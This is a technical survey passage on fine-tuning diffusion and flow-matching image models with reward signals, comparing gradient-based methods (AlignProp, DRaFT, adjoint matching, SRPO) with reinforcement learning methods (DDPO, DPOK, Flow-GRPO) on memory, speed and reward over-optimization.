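Two groups published the method for long denoising chains within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp, and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, short for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning. Both mainly used DDIM, a deterministic sampler, with 50 steps.

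### One term for every step

Write a denoising step as $x_{t-1}=f_\theta(x_t,t)$, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to $x_t$. The same weights $\theta$ act at every step, so by the chain rule the gradient of the reward $r$ has one term per step:

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla r(x_0)^{\top}\,J_1J_2\cdots J_{t-1}\;\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta}$$

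The term for the last step, $t=1$, contains no $J$ because changing the weights at that step alters the image directly. Changing them at $t=50$ alters $x_{49}$, and the effect then passes through 49 more steps before it reaches the image.

In principle, this formula resolves the complaint that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance. For the image just generated, it gives the effect of a small change at each step on the final score. The difficulties are computing it and using the result.

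### From a terabyte to 15 gigabytes

Backpropagation evaluates each product from left to right, so it never has to build the huge matrices $J_t$. But it needs the activations, the intermediate outputs of every layer, from the pass that generated the image. In pre-training, the program runs a single denoising step, updates the weights and discards the activations. Here it must keep the activations from every step until the sampler has finished and the reward model has scored the result, so storage grows in proportion to $T$.

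Prabhudesai and colleagues calculated how much memory it takes to train Stable Diffusion v1.5. Ordinary training on one image at a time takes about 20 GB. Sending gradients back through 50 denoising steps would take about 1 TB, while the A100 processors they used hold at most 80 GB each.

Their first remedy was low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable correction, the product of a tall, thin matrix $B$ and a short, wide matrix $A$:

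$$h = Wx + BAx$$

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and a correction of width 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In Stable Diffusion, LoRA reduced the trained weights from 800 million to 800,000, yet memory only halved, to about 500 GB. The likely reason is that Adam, the optimizer, keeps two running averages for every trained weight as well as its gradient. At four bytes per number, these come to 9.6 GB for 800 million weights, about half of the original 20 GB. LoRA removes nearly all of that but leaves most of the activations. (The program stores the averages only once, however many steps there are, so multiplying all 20 GB by 50 probably overstates the total. It would still run to hundreds of gigabytes.)

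The second remedy, gradient checkpointing, saved more memory than the first. The program stores a few activations during the forward pass and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them. DRaFT stores only the input to each denoising step. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, with 64 × 64 × 4 numbers, so 50 stored latents take about 3 MB. During the backward pass, the program reruns one step, uses its activations and discards them before moving to the next. With checkpointing, AlignProp needed 15 GB, less than ordinary training of all the weights, and the whole chain of denoising steps fitted on one GPU.

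Checkpointing slows training because the network runs once to generate the image and again to rebuild the activations before the backward pass. According to Prabhudesai and colleagues, this doubles the processing per training step. They also tried EDICT, an invertible sampler that lets a program reconstruct earlier states instead of saving them, but it took twice as long as checkpointing and reached a lower reward.

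Both remedies, checkpointing for neural networks (2016) and LoRA (2021), existed before Stable Diffusion was released. Memory still influenced the early work, though. Fan and Lee, whose policy gradient method preceded DDPO, considered backpropagating through the sampler but chose reinforcement learning because of memory and because gradients might explode or vanish, according to Clark and colleagues.

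### Longer gradients, worse models

The worry about exploding gradients was justified. Clark and colleagues had solved the memory problem but still got poor results when they sent gradients through every denoising step. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 updates to raise its score from Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on nearly 800,000 human choices between images. Between runs they varied $K$, the number of final denoising steps that the gradient passed through.

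| Steps in the gradient, $K$ | HPSv2 after training (0.2695 before) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3467 |
| 5 | 0.3500 |
| 10 | 0.3431 |
| 30 | 0.3116 |
| 50 | 0.3033 |

Sending gradients back through all 50 steps achieved less than half the gain of sending them back through five, although each update took far more computation. Results on a separate score for aesthetic quality also worsened when gradients went back through more than 10 steps.

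The products of $J$ matrices explain how this can happen. If every step stretched a small change by 10%, 49 steps would magnify it about 107 times, and if every step shrank it by 10%, less than 1% would remain. In DRaFT the gradients grew with $K$, so Clark and colleagues clipped them, scaling down any gradient longer than a set limit. A tight limit helped substantially with $K=50$, but with $K=1$ the limit made almost no difference across a millionfold range. Clipping did not close the gap, probably because it changes only the gradient's length. For $K$ above 30, the gradient was nearly at right angles to the one for $K=1$, apparently because the terms from early steps outweighed the term from the last step.

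AlignProp failed differently with the full chain, generating the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Prabhudesai and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization, with the model learning to maximize the reward at the expense of everything else. Backpropagating through the full chain therefore remained difficult even after the memory problem was solved.

### Where to stop the gradient

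Both groups kept the full sampler and shortened only the backward pass, by inserting a stop-gradient operation at some point in the chain. The operation leaves the noisy image unchanged on the forward pass but treats it as a constant on the backward pass, so earlier steps contribute nothing to the update. Clark and colleagues wrote several methods as versions of one algorithm that differ mainly in where they place this operation.

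The oldest of them is ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published in April 2023 with the reward model ImageReward. ReFL draws a random step near the end of sampling, stops there and jumps straight to a predicted clean image:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The reward model scores this prediction, and the gradient passes back through one network call. The prediction is accurate only when little noise remains, so ReFL is limited to late denoising steps.

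DRaFT-K runs all the denoising steps to generate an image, then sends the gradient back through the last $K$ of them. AlignProp draws a new $K$ between 0 and 50 for every update. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") sends the gradient back through only the last step, but does so for several noised copies of each image. To make each copy, it adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it with one network call and scores the result. Using two copies adds about 10% to the computation and roughly doubles the learning speed, because averaging over several noise draws reduces the gradient's variance.

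| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT, full chain | All 50 | Finished image |
| DRaFT-K | Last $K$ | Finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | Last step, repeated with fresh noise | Finished image and its reconstructions |
| ReFL | One late step, chosen at random | One-jump prediction |
| AlignProp | Last $K$, with $K$ drawn afresh each time | Finished image |

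On HPSv2, DRaFT-LV came out best with 0.3536. ReFL reached 0.3427, slightly below DRaFT-1.

Training on only the last of 50 steps can still change the image a lot, because the model uses the same weights at every step and an update computed at the last one also affects the earlier ones. Clark and colleagues checked this by turning on the LoRA weights only for the final part of sampling. The images changed substantially only when the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

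The two groups' results conflict on the best value of $K$. Prabhudesai and colleagues report an average reward of 2.91 with $K=1$, 3.14 with $K=10$ and 3.30 with a random $K$, again using HPSv2 but on a scale about ten times as large. In their experiments, backpropagating through more steps helped, whereas in DRaFT it did little up to 10 steps and then hurt. Prabhudesai and colleagues also write that DRaFT does not backpropagate through the full chain, and that this might prevent it from changing the content of an image. However, the DRaFT paper shows that Clark and colleagues did test the full chain and switched to truncation because it worked better.

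AlignProp's run with $K=1$ looks weak. It started from about 2.74 and gained 0.17, whereas DRaFT-1 gained the equivalent of 0.77, so the comparison may understate what a short gradient can do. The learning rate might explain why training through the full chain collapsed in AlignProp but was only slow in DRaFT. AlignProp used 0.001 and the large DRaFT runs used 0.0002, and larger steps along an unstable gradient would do more damage.

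### Speed compared with reinforcement learning

DDPO is a policy gradient method, so it never uses the derivative of the reward. Clark and colleagues compared DDPO with DRaFT on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10, using 45 animal names as prompts. They report that their methods raised this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

The original DDPO results on this reward came from code with a bug, so Clark and colleagues obtained corrected results from DDPO's developers. In these, DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries to the reward model. The chart measures sample efficiency, the score reached for a given number of queries. Each query takes more compute in DRaFT because it includes a backward pass, so the factor of 200 is not a ratio of training times.

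On four A100 GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, whereas DDPO took about 23 hours. The model already scored 2.74 before fine-tuning, so this comparison covers only the start of training. AlignProp was still ahead after 100 epochs, scoring 3.32 on new prompts to DDPO's 2.93. In 500 comparisons, human raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's 82.4% of the time and its match to the prompt 63.6% of the time.

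DDPO was much slower than AlignProp and DRaFT despite having exact likelihoods for its denoising steps, so an approximate likelihood can't be the reason. This bears on the claim that the missing likelihood held diffusion models back. AlignProp and DRaFT are faster because the derivative of the reward gives a direction for every pixel, whereas a policy gradient uses one number per image. They need a differentiable reward, but some rewards that aren't differentiable can be rewritten so that they are. Clark and colleagues did this with JPEG compression to train a model to make easily compressed pictures. A person's rating has no derivative, so developers must first train a network to predict it.

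### What a shortened gradient leaves out

Stopping after $K$ steps removes every term with $t>K$ from the sum. The resulting gradient is biased, meaning it differs from the true one no matter how many images it is averaged over. It includes the weights' effect on the reward through the last $K$ steps but leaves out their effect through the earlier ones.

Leaving earlier steps out of the gradient matters because different steps affect different aspects of the image. When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the trained LoRA weights for ten steps at a time, they found that the early steps mainly determined an image's content and the late steps its fine detail. A gradient from only the last step can still change the content, because all the steps share the same weights, but it contains no information about whether that change raises the reward.

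Choosing $K$ at random reduces AlignProp's bias but doesn't remove it, because the last denoising step contributes to nearly every update and the first to only a few percent of them. Correcting this would require giving more weight to the terms that are included less often, as the method of Tallec and Ollivier that inspired AlignProp does. The published AlignProp formula adds the included terms without such weights.

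*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) measures the trade-off on video. The method trains Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, and takes its reward from a frozen vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures. The questions concern the match to the prompt, visual quality and physical plausibility. The reward rises when the network assigns a higher probability to a set of reference answers. With 25 denoising steps and clips of 49 frames, a longer gradient improved the overall score on VBench-2.0, a video benchmark:

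| Steps in the gradient, $K$ | VBench-2.0 (52.99 before training) | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

Three runs with $K=4$ had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the last increase, 0.33, is close to noise, and training through a single step produced no detectable improvement. In DRaFT, by contrast, one step was almost enough, which suggests that the best $K$ depends on the model and the reward.

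Memory again limited the experiment, which ran on 80 GB GPUs. $K=4$ fitted only with checkpointing, a lighter decoder and a sample of ten frames for the vision-language model. Each additional step used another 6 or 7 GB, so all 25 would need around 200 GB at the same rate. These figures don't show whether the score would keep rising with more steps, level off or fall as it did in DRaFT.

The direct gradient was still competitive on compute. An update took 23.7 seconds, compared with 75 for Flow-GRPO, which has to generate a group of videos for each prompt. The selected *Diffusion-DRF* model trained for more updates, so the totals were similar, at 158 and 167 GPU-hours. In a blind test of prompt fidelity, raters preferred the *Diffusion-DRF* videos in 29% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 17%, with ties in the rest.

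### A fast way to exploit the reward model

A method that raises the reward quickly also exploits the reward model's mistakes quickly. In Clark and colleagues' aesthetic experiment, the images improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. They tried to preserve variety by randomly disabling up to 95% of the reward network's units and by adding a reward bonus for differences between images, but neither worked well. Scaling down the LoRA weights after training, which moves the model partway back to its starting point, reduced overfitting better than early stopping or a KL penalty.

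The DRaFT paper also measured how much of the improvement was specific to one reward model. Training DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, while training it on PickScore, a different network built from human choices, raised that score by only 0.018. Some of the difference reflects disagreement between the two groups of raters, but much of the larger gain was evidently specific to the HPSv2 network.

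Researchers also follow a network's gradient with respect to its input to make adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that fool a classifier. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) point to this weakness and object that most earlier methods largely ignore the original model's distribution. The simplest reward-gradient methods only increase the score, whereas preference training of language models aims for the reference model's distribution tilted towards high rewards, which keeps much of its variety.

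### Adjoint matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, working at Meta, replaced the long gradient with a separate regression problem at each step. Their program first generates an image without storing any activations for training. It differentiates the reward with respect to the finished image, then carries the resulting vector back one step at a time, using the derivatives of the frozen base model. At step $t$ this vector, $g_t$, estimates how a small change in $x_t$ would affect the final score. The program then trains the network to change its velocity in that direction. In a simple version for deterministic samplers, with velocity pointing from noise to image, the loss at each step is

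$$\big\lVert\,\big(v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\mathrm{base}}(x_t,t)\big)-\lambda\,g_t\,\big\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Each regression differentiates a single network call with respect to the weights, so the program never needs the activations of the whole chain at once. It still has to calculate $g_t$ for every step, which takes time, and errors can build up on the way back.

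Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also explain why the KL penalty, routine in language models, works poorly in diffusion models. The starting noise influences the final image, and they prove that a KL penalty along the denoising path therefore produces a distorted version of the tilted distribution. Language models avoid this problem because they have no starting noise. To fix it in diffusion models, they fine-tune with a "memoryless" sampler, which adds enormous noise at the start and almost none at the end, so that the finished image doesn't depend on the initial noise. After training, developers can return to the deterministic sampler.

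In *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dropped the memoryless sampler, even though the result then no longer matches the tilted distribution exactly. They also tested how much of the denoising chain the method needs. Their largest model was FLUX.2-Klein-4B, a flow matching model with four billion parameters. They sampled it in 20 steps and trained it on HPSv2. Coverage measures how much of the original model's range of images remains after training.

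| Method | Seconds per update | HPSv2 (0.290 before) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | 24.7 | 0.458 | 0.080 |
| ReFL | 24.1 | 0.466 | 0.047 |
| Adjoint matching, last step | 32.2 | 0.413 | 0.376 |
| Adjoint matching, last 3 steps | 65.3 | 0.422 | 0.306 |
| Adjoint matching, all 20 steps | 345.5 | 0.382 | 0.262 |

The full chain took more than ten times as long as the last step alone and scored lower on HPSv2. A smaller image model, SiT-XL/2, showed the same pattern, scoring 0.290 with all 50 steps and 0.316 with the last ten. Long chains therefore gave worse results even in a method designed to avoid storing them. Guo and colleagues attribute this to accumulated error and to the useful signal being concentrated near the end of denoising.

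Adjoint matching preserved several times more of the original variety than DRaFT or ReFL, but its reward was somewhat lower. A version that penalizes large changes differently reached a reward of 0.470, higher than both DRaFT and ReFL, but its coverage fell to 0.139. Part of adjoint matching's apparent advantage therefore comes from a different balance between reward and variety.

### Reaching the early steps in one jump

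In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) argue against concentrating training on the final denoising steps. They trained a model on the first quarter of the noise levels, the last quarter or the whole range, and asked annotators which images looked over-processed or lacked detail. Training on the last quarter alone produced markedly more of these faults. Guo and colleagues judged truncation largely by automatic scores, so the best steps to train for high scores may not be the best for good pictures.

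To train the early steps without a long chain, Shen and colleagues start from a finished image $x_0$ and add noise $\epsilon$ that the program remembers, giving $x_t=a_tx_0+s_t\epsilon$, where $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the proportions of image and noise. The network's prediction removes only a small share $\delta$ of the noise, and the program subtracts the rest exactly:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\delta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-(s_t-\delta)\,\epsilon}{a_t}=x_0+\frac{\delta}{a_t}\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)$$

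In the second form, the network's error contributes only in proportion to $\delta$, so the reward model receives a recognizable picture even at high noise levels, where ReFL's jump fails. The gradient passes through one network call for any $t$. Shen and colleagues call this method Direct-Align.

The full method, SRPO (Semantic Relative Preference Optimization), also changes the reward. It scores each image twice, once with desirable words added to the prompt, such as "Realistic photo", and once with undesirable ones, such as "CG Render", and trains on the difference. Reward model biases that affect both scores, such as higher scores for red tones, largely cancel out.

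One comparison of these methods used FLUX.1-dev, a large flow matching model, with version 2.1 of HPSv2 as the reward. It included reimplementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, as well as DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Annotators rated images for 500 prompts.

| Method | GPU-hours | HPSv2.1 | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | – | 0.289 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 16 | 0.298 | 3.1% |
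| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 0.296 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 0.297 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 16 | 0.294 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 0.289 | 29.4% |

Every method that raised the reward score lowered the share of excellent ratings, whether it used direct gradients or reinforcement learning. SRPO left the score unchanged and increased the share of excellent ratings more than fivefold. The comparison favours SRPO somewhat, because it used added words to request realism, one of the qualities that annotators graded. But Direct-Align on its own, which already sends gradients to the early denoising steps with little computation, did worse than the untrained model. Most of SRPO's improvement must therefore have come from its changes to the reward function, and for a model as strong as FLUX.1-dev, the quality of that function mattered more than how far back the gradient went through the denoising steps.

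## DDPO and Flow-GRPO: reinforcement learning over denoising steps

Reinforcement learning needs only one number as the reward for each image, such as a file size, an object count or a person's rating, and the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. The drawback is that training must use trial and error to find which changes raise that number.

### The finished image as one action

Reward-weighted regression is the version closest to ordinary training. It treats the prompt as the situation and the finished image as a single action. The model generates images, a reward function scores them, and the program trains the model on them with the usual denoising loss, multiplied by a weight such as

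$$w(x_0,c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\kappa\,r(x_0,c)\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how strongly the weight favours high rewards, and $Z$ rescales the weights. A cruder version keeps only the best-scoring images. Lee and colleagues' method from early 2023 was a single round of this procedure. Later versions alternate between generating and training.

The method's theory assumes a true log-likelihood, which the denoising loss only approximates. The method also wastes information by using only the final image, even though the program could have saved every noisy version while generating it.

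### Each denoising step as an action

DDPO keeps the whole trajectory. Black and colleagues describe denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning:

| Element | In denoising |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt $c$, step number $t$ and noisy image $x_t$ |
| Action | The next, less noisy image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | The Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ from which the sampler draws |
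| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step, zero before it |

The goal is to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The density of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the expected reward becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

The formula averages over trajectories that the current model generates. It doesn't include the density of the finished image, which would require the intractable integral.

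Each term has a simple meaning. If the sampler drew $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is random noise, then

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} z_t$$

A high reward therefore moves the predicted mean towards the noise that the sampler drew, and a low reward moves it away. DDPO measures how high a reward is by subtracting the running average reward for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage $A$, is negative for images that score below their prompt's average.

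This basic policy gradient allows only one update per batch, since the formula assumes that the images come from the current model. To reuse a batch for several updates, Black and colleagues correct for the change in the model with an importance ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The denominator is the density under the model that generated the batch. As in PPO, the training objective for each step is then

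$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Clipping sets the gradient for a well-rewarded step to zero once an update has made that step more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before. It does the same for a badly rewarded step that has become less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely. DDPO needed an unusually small $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001.

*Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this description of denoising, applying it to models that generate an image in only a few steps.

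### What DDPO achieved in 2023

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps and used three kinds of reward. The simplest was the size of the image after JPEG compression, which they either minimized or maximized, using the names of 398 animals as prompts. The second was aesthetic quality, scored by the LAION predictor, a network trained on 176,000 human ratings. The prompts for this reward were the names of 45 common animals. The third was how well the image matched its prompt, which combined one of the 45 animals with one of three activities, as in "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt.

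DDPO beat both versions of reward-weighted regression on file size and aesthetics with the same number of reward queries. It also improved how well images matched their prompts, including prompts with animals and activities outside the training set. Before DDPO training, the model had never produced a dolphin on a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because no image would have earned a useful reward, but the model improved on it by learning from easier prompts.

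DDPO's advantage over reward-weighted regression may come partly from its use of exact likelihoods, but the methods also differed in other ways. DDPO generated 256 new images per round and reward-weighted regression generated 10,000, so reward-weighted regression trained on older data. Black and colleagues tested whether this mattered by having reward-weighted regression generate new images more often, which helped up to a point but never closed the gap. They did not isolate the effect of negative weights. Reward-weighted regression has none, so it can train the model to imitate good images but can't push it away from bad ones, while DDPO does both.

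Models trained with DDPO also exploited their rewards. A model rewarded for large image files ended up producing pure noise. Another, asked for a given number of animals, learned to write something like the number into the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA accepted it. Black and colleagues added no penalty for drifting from the original model. Instead, they inspected the images and chose the last version before quality declined.

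### A penalty for drift at every step

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar method at the same time and included a KL penalty. They wanted to penalize changes in the distribution of finished images, but that requires the intractable marginal density again. Instead they proved an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

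Each term on the right is the squared distance between the two models' predicted means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. The sum is a true bound, unlike the ELBO difference in preference training, so keeping it small guarantees that the images stay close to the original distribution. It can be stricter than necessary, because it also penalizes a model that reaches the same images through different intermediate steps.

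Fan and colleagues found that DPOK generally beat supervised fine-tuning on image quality and on how well images matched the prompt. Black and colleagues later ran DDPO on four of DPOK's prompts, with the same reward model and no KL penalty, and got higher scores on all four. On one prompt, "four wolves in the park", a separate aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, a sign that the model had started to exploit the reward.

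### What one update costs

DDPO took about four hours on a 64-core TPU system to process 50,000 images with a model that is small by current standards. Most of the computation comes from running the network at every denoising step, first to generate the images and then to train on them.

With 40 denoising steps per image, generating a group of 24 images, the size Flow-GRPO later used for each prompt, takes $24\times40=960$ network passes. Training on every step takes another 960 forward and 960 backward passes, and a KL penalty adds 960 passes through the reference model.

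| Work for 24 images | 40 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the images | 960 forward passes | 240 |
| Training on every saved step | 960 forward and 960 backward | 240 and 240 |
| Reference model for the KL penalty | 960 forward | 240 |
| Total, counting a backward pass as two forward passes | 4,800 | 1,200 |

Many image models also use guidance, which blends a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. Keeping guidance on during training doubles the number of passes.

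The resulting gradient is also very noisy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can learn only one shift of the latent, applied equally at every step, and that the reward depends linearly on the total noise the sampler adds. The gradient estimated from one image is then about $\sqrt D$ times as long as the true gradient, where $D$ is the number of values in the latent, and nearly all of the excess is random. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 values, so the factor is 128. Averaging over DDPO's 256 images still leaves noise eight times as large as the true gradient.

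In this case the number of steps cancels out, because every step adds to both the signal and the noise. If each of 50 steps needed its own shift, the factor for one image would rise from 128 to about 900. A real network falls between these two cases, because it uses the same weights at every step but also takes the step number as input. A longer chain therefore hurts mainly when different steps need different changes. The size of each action may matter just as much, because a language model picks one token at a time, while a denoising step draws thousands of random numbers at once. DRaFT uses the reward gradient instead of guessing from random samples, which is why it needed so many fewer images than DDPO.

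### Making a deterministic sampler random

By 2025 the leading open image models used flow matching, and DDPO can't train them with their usual deterministic sampler. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) points out that because each $x_t$ leads to exactly one next image, the sampler has no transition density and the importance ratio $\rho_t$ is undefined. The policy also can't explore, because images for the same prompt differ only in their starting noise.

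*Flow-GRPO* solves both problems by adding noise at every step and correcting the sampler so that, in theory, it still produces the same distribution of images. For example, suppose a set of points on a line has mean 0 and variance 1. Adding noise with variance $\sigma^2\Delta$ increases the variance of the points by that amount. Multiplying every point by $1-\sigma^2\Delta/2$ beforehand lowers the variance by almost exactly $\sigma^2\Delta$, so each point moves at random but the overall distribution stays almost the same.

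For a general distribution, the inward pull follows the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more probable images. A flow matching model already provides it. With $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, the network's velocity gives an estimate of the noise in the image:

$$\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t),\qquad \nabla\log p_t(x_t)\approx-\frac{\hat x_1}{t}$$

A denoising step of length $\Delta$ then becomes

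$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t)-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\,\hat x_1+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon$$

The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes a little more of the predicted noise, and the fourth adds fresh noise to compensate. This makes the step a draw from a Gaussian, so DDPO's formulas apply and the model needs no retraining first.

Song and colleagues had described the underlying mathematics, matching random and deterministic samplers for diffusion models, in 2020, five years before Flow-GRPO. A lack of theory therefore can't explain why reinforcement learning came late to flow matching models.

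With a noise setting of 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising the setting improved results up to 0.7, after which they levelled off. Much larger values ruined the images, so every reward was zero.

The conversion is also exact only for infinitely small steps and a perfect network. With 40 steps, random and deterministic samples look the same, but with 10 steps the random ones have shifted colours and blurred details. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* traces this to excess noise that builds up over the steps, and instead uses an update that keeps the noise at the intended level. The cleaner images gave the reward model a better signal and sped up training.

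### Groups of images and shorter runs

Flow-GRPO generates $G=24$ images for each prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four images for the same prompt have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every denoising step of an image receives that image's advantage. DDPO had already compared images for the same prompt, using running averages. Flow-GRPO computes the average within the group, so it needs no history for each prompt and can draw prompts from a very large set.

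To save computation, Flow-GRPO trains on images generated in 10 steps, although the finished model uses 40. The 10-step images look worse, but training depends only on how the images in a group compare with one another. In experiments without a KL penalty, this made training more than four times as fast and left the final reward unchanged, so most of the 40 steps were unnecessary during training. Cutting the number to five brought no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed learning.

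*Flow-GRPO* reports its largest gains on tasks that a program can check. GenEval uses an object detector to test whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, above GPT-4o's 84%. The model's score for placing objects correctly rose from 24% to 99%. In a separate task, writing given words on a sign, its accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

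GenEval's own tools generated the training prompts and scored the images, so the model trained on the same kind of prompts and scoring used in the test. Some of the skill still transferred. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised the model's accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while the score for textures fell slightly.

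The KL penalty had little effect on scores for the trained task but a large effect on the other scores. These include DeQA, which measures image quality, and ImageReward, both computed on images generated from general prompts unrelated to the training tasks.

| Training task | KL penalty | Task accuracy | DeQA (4.07 before) | ImageReward (0.87 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
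| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text on signs | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |

With PickScore as the reward, training without the penalty didn't harm image quality, but the model produced nearly identical images from different starting noise. The penalty prevented this but made training take longer. Black and colleagues had left it out partly because research on language models suggested that it might work no better than stopping training early. The penalty did more than that in Flow-GRPO, where the model trained with it reached the same reward as the model trained without it and produced better images.

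*Flow-GRPO* also compares its method with others that generated new images during training. Flow-GRPO did best by a wide margin, an online version of DPO came second, and reward-weighted regression showed no improvement during training. Both DPO and reward-weighted regression replace the likelihood with an approximation, so the approximation alone can't explain why the latter didn't improve.

The experiments ran on 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs. According to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Flow-GRPO had reached only 72% on GenEval after 400 GPU-hours, so reaching 95% must have taken considerably more. That is a lot of compute for a model with about 2.5 billion parameters, especially since Flow-GRPO trained only small LoRA corrections at a resolution of 512 × 512 pixels.

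### Training with noise, generating without it

After training, developers usually switch back to the deterministic sampler, but reinforcement learning can break the match between it and the stochastic sampler used in training. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the improvement remains after the switch, using a model trained with DDPO and ImageReward from a starting score of 0.32.

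| Noise during training (1.0 = usual amount) | Score with random sampler | Score with deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain remained in every case, and slightly more noise than usual gave the best deterministic results. Sheng and colleagues also found that the difference between the samplers shrank during training.

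### Which step earned the reward?

Flow-GRPO gives all ten denoising steps of an image the same credit. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour, a later step corrects it, and the final image scores well, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, estimates what each step contributed. From every noisy version $x_t$, the program runs a quick deterministic preview of the finished image, using five small steps, and the reward model scores it. The credit for a step is the change in this score:

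$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t$$

The changes over a trajectory add up to the final image's score minus the first preview's score, so the method divides the total improvement among the steps without changing the goal. The preview scores often fell before rising, and the early steps, which determine the layout, produced the largest changes.

The method needed a third to half as many updates as Flow-GRPO to reach a given reward. But the previews made generating and scoring a batch take 1.8 to 3.8 times as long, depending on the reward model, so the overall time saving was 20 to 40%. If poor credit assignment were the main reason reinforcement learning is slow on diffusion models, a separate reward for each step should have saved more.

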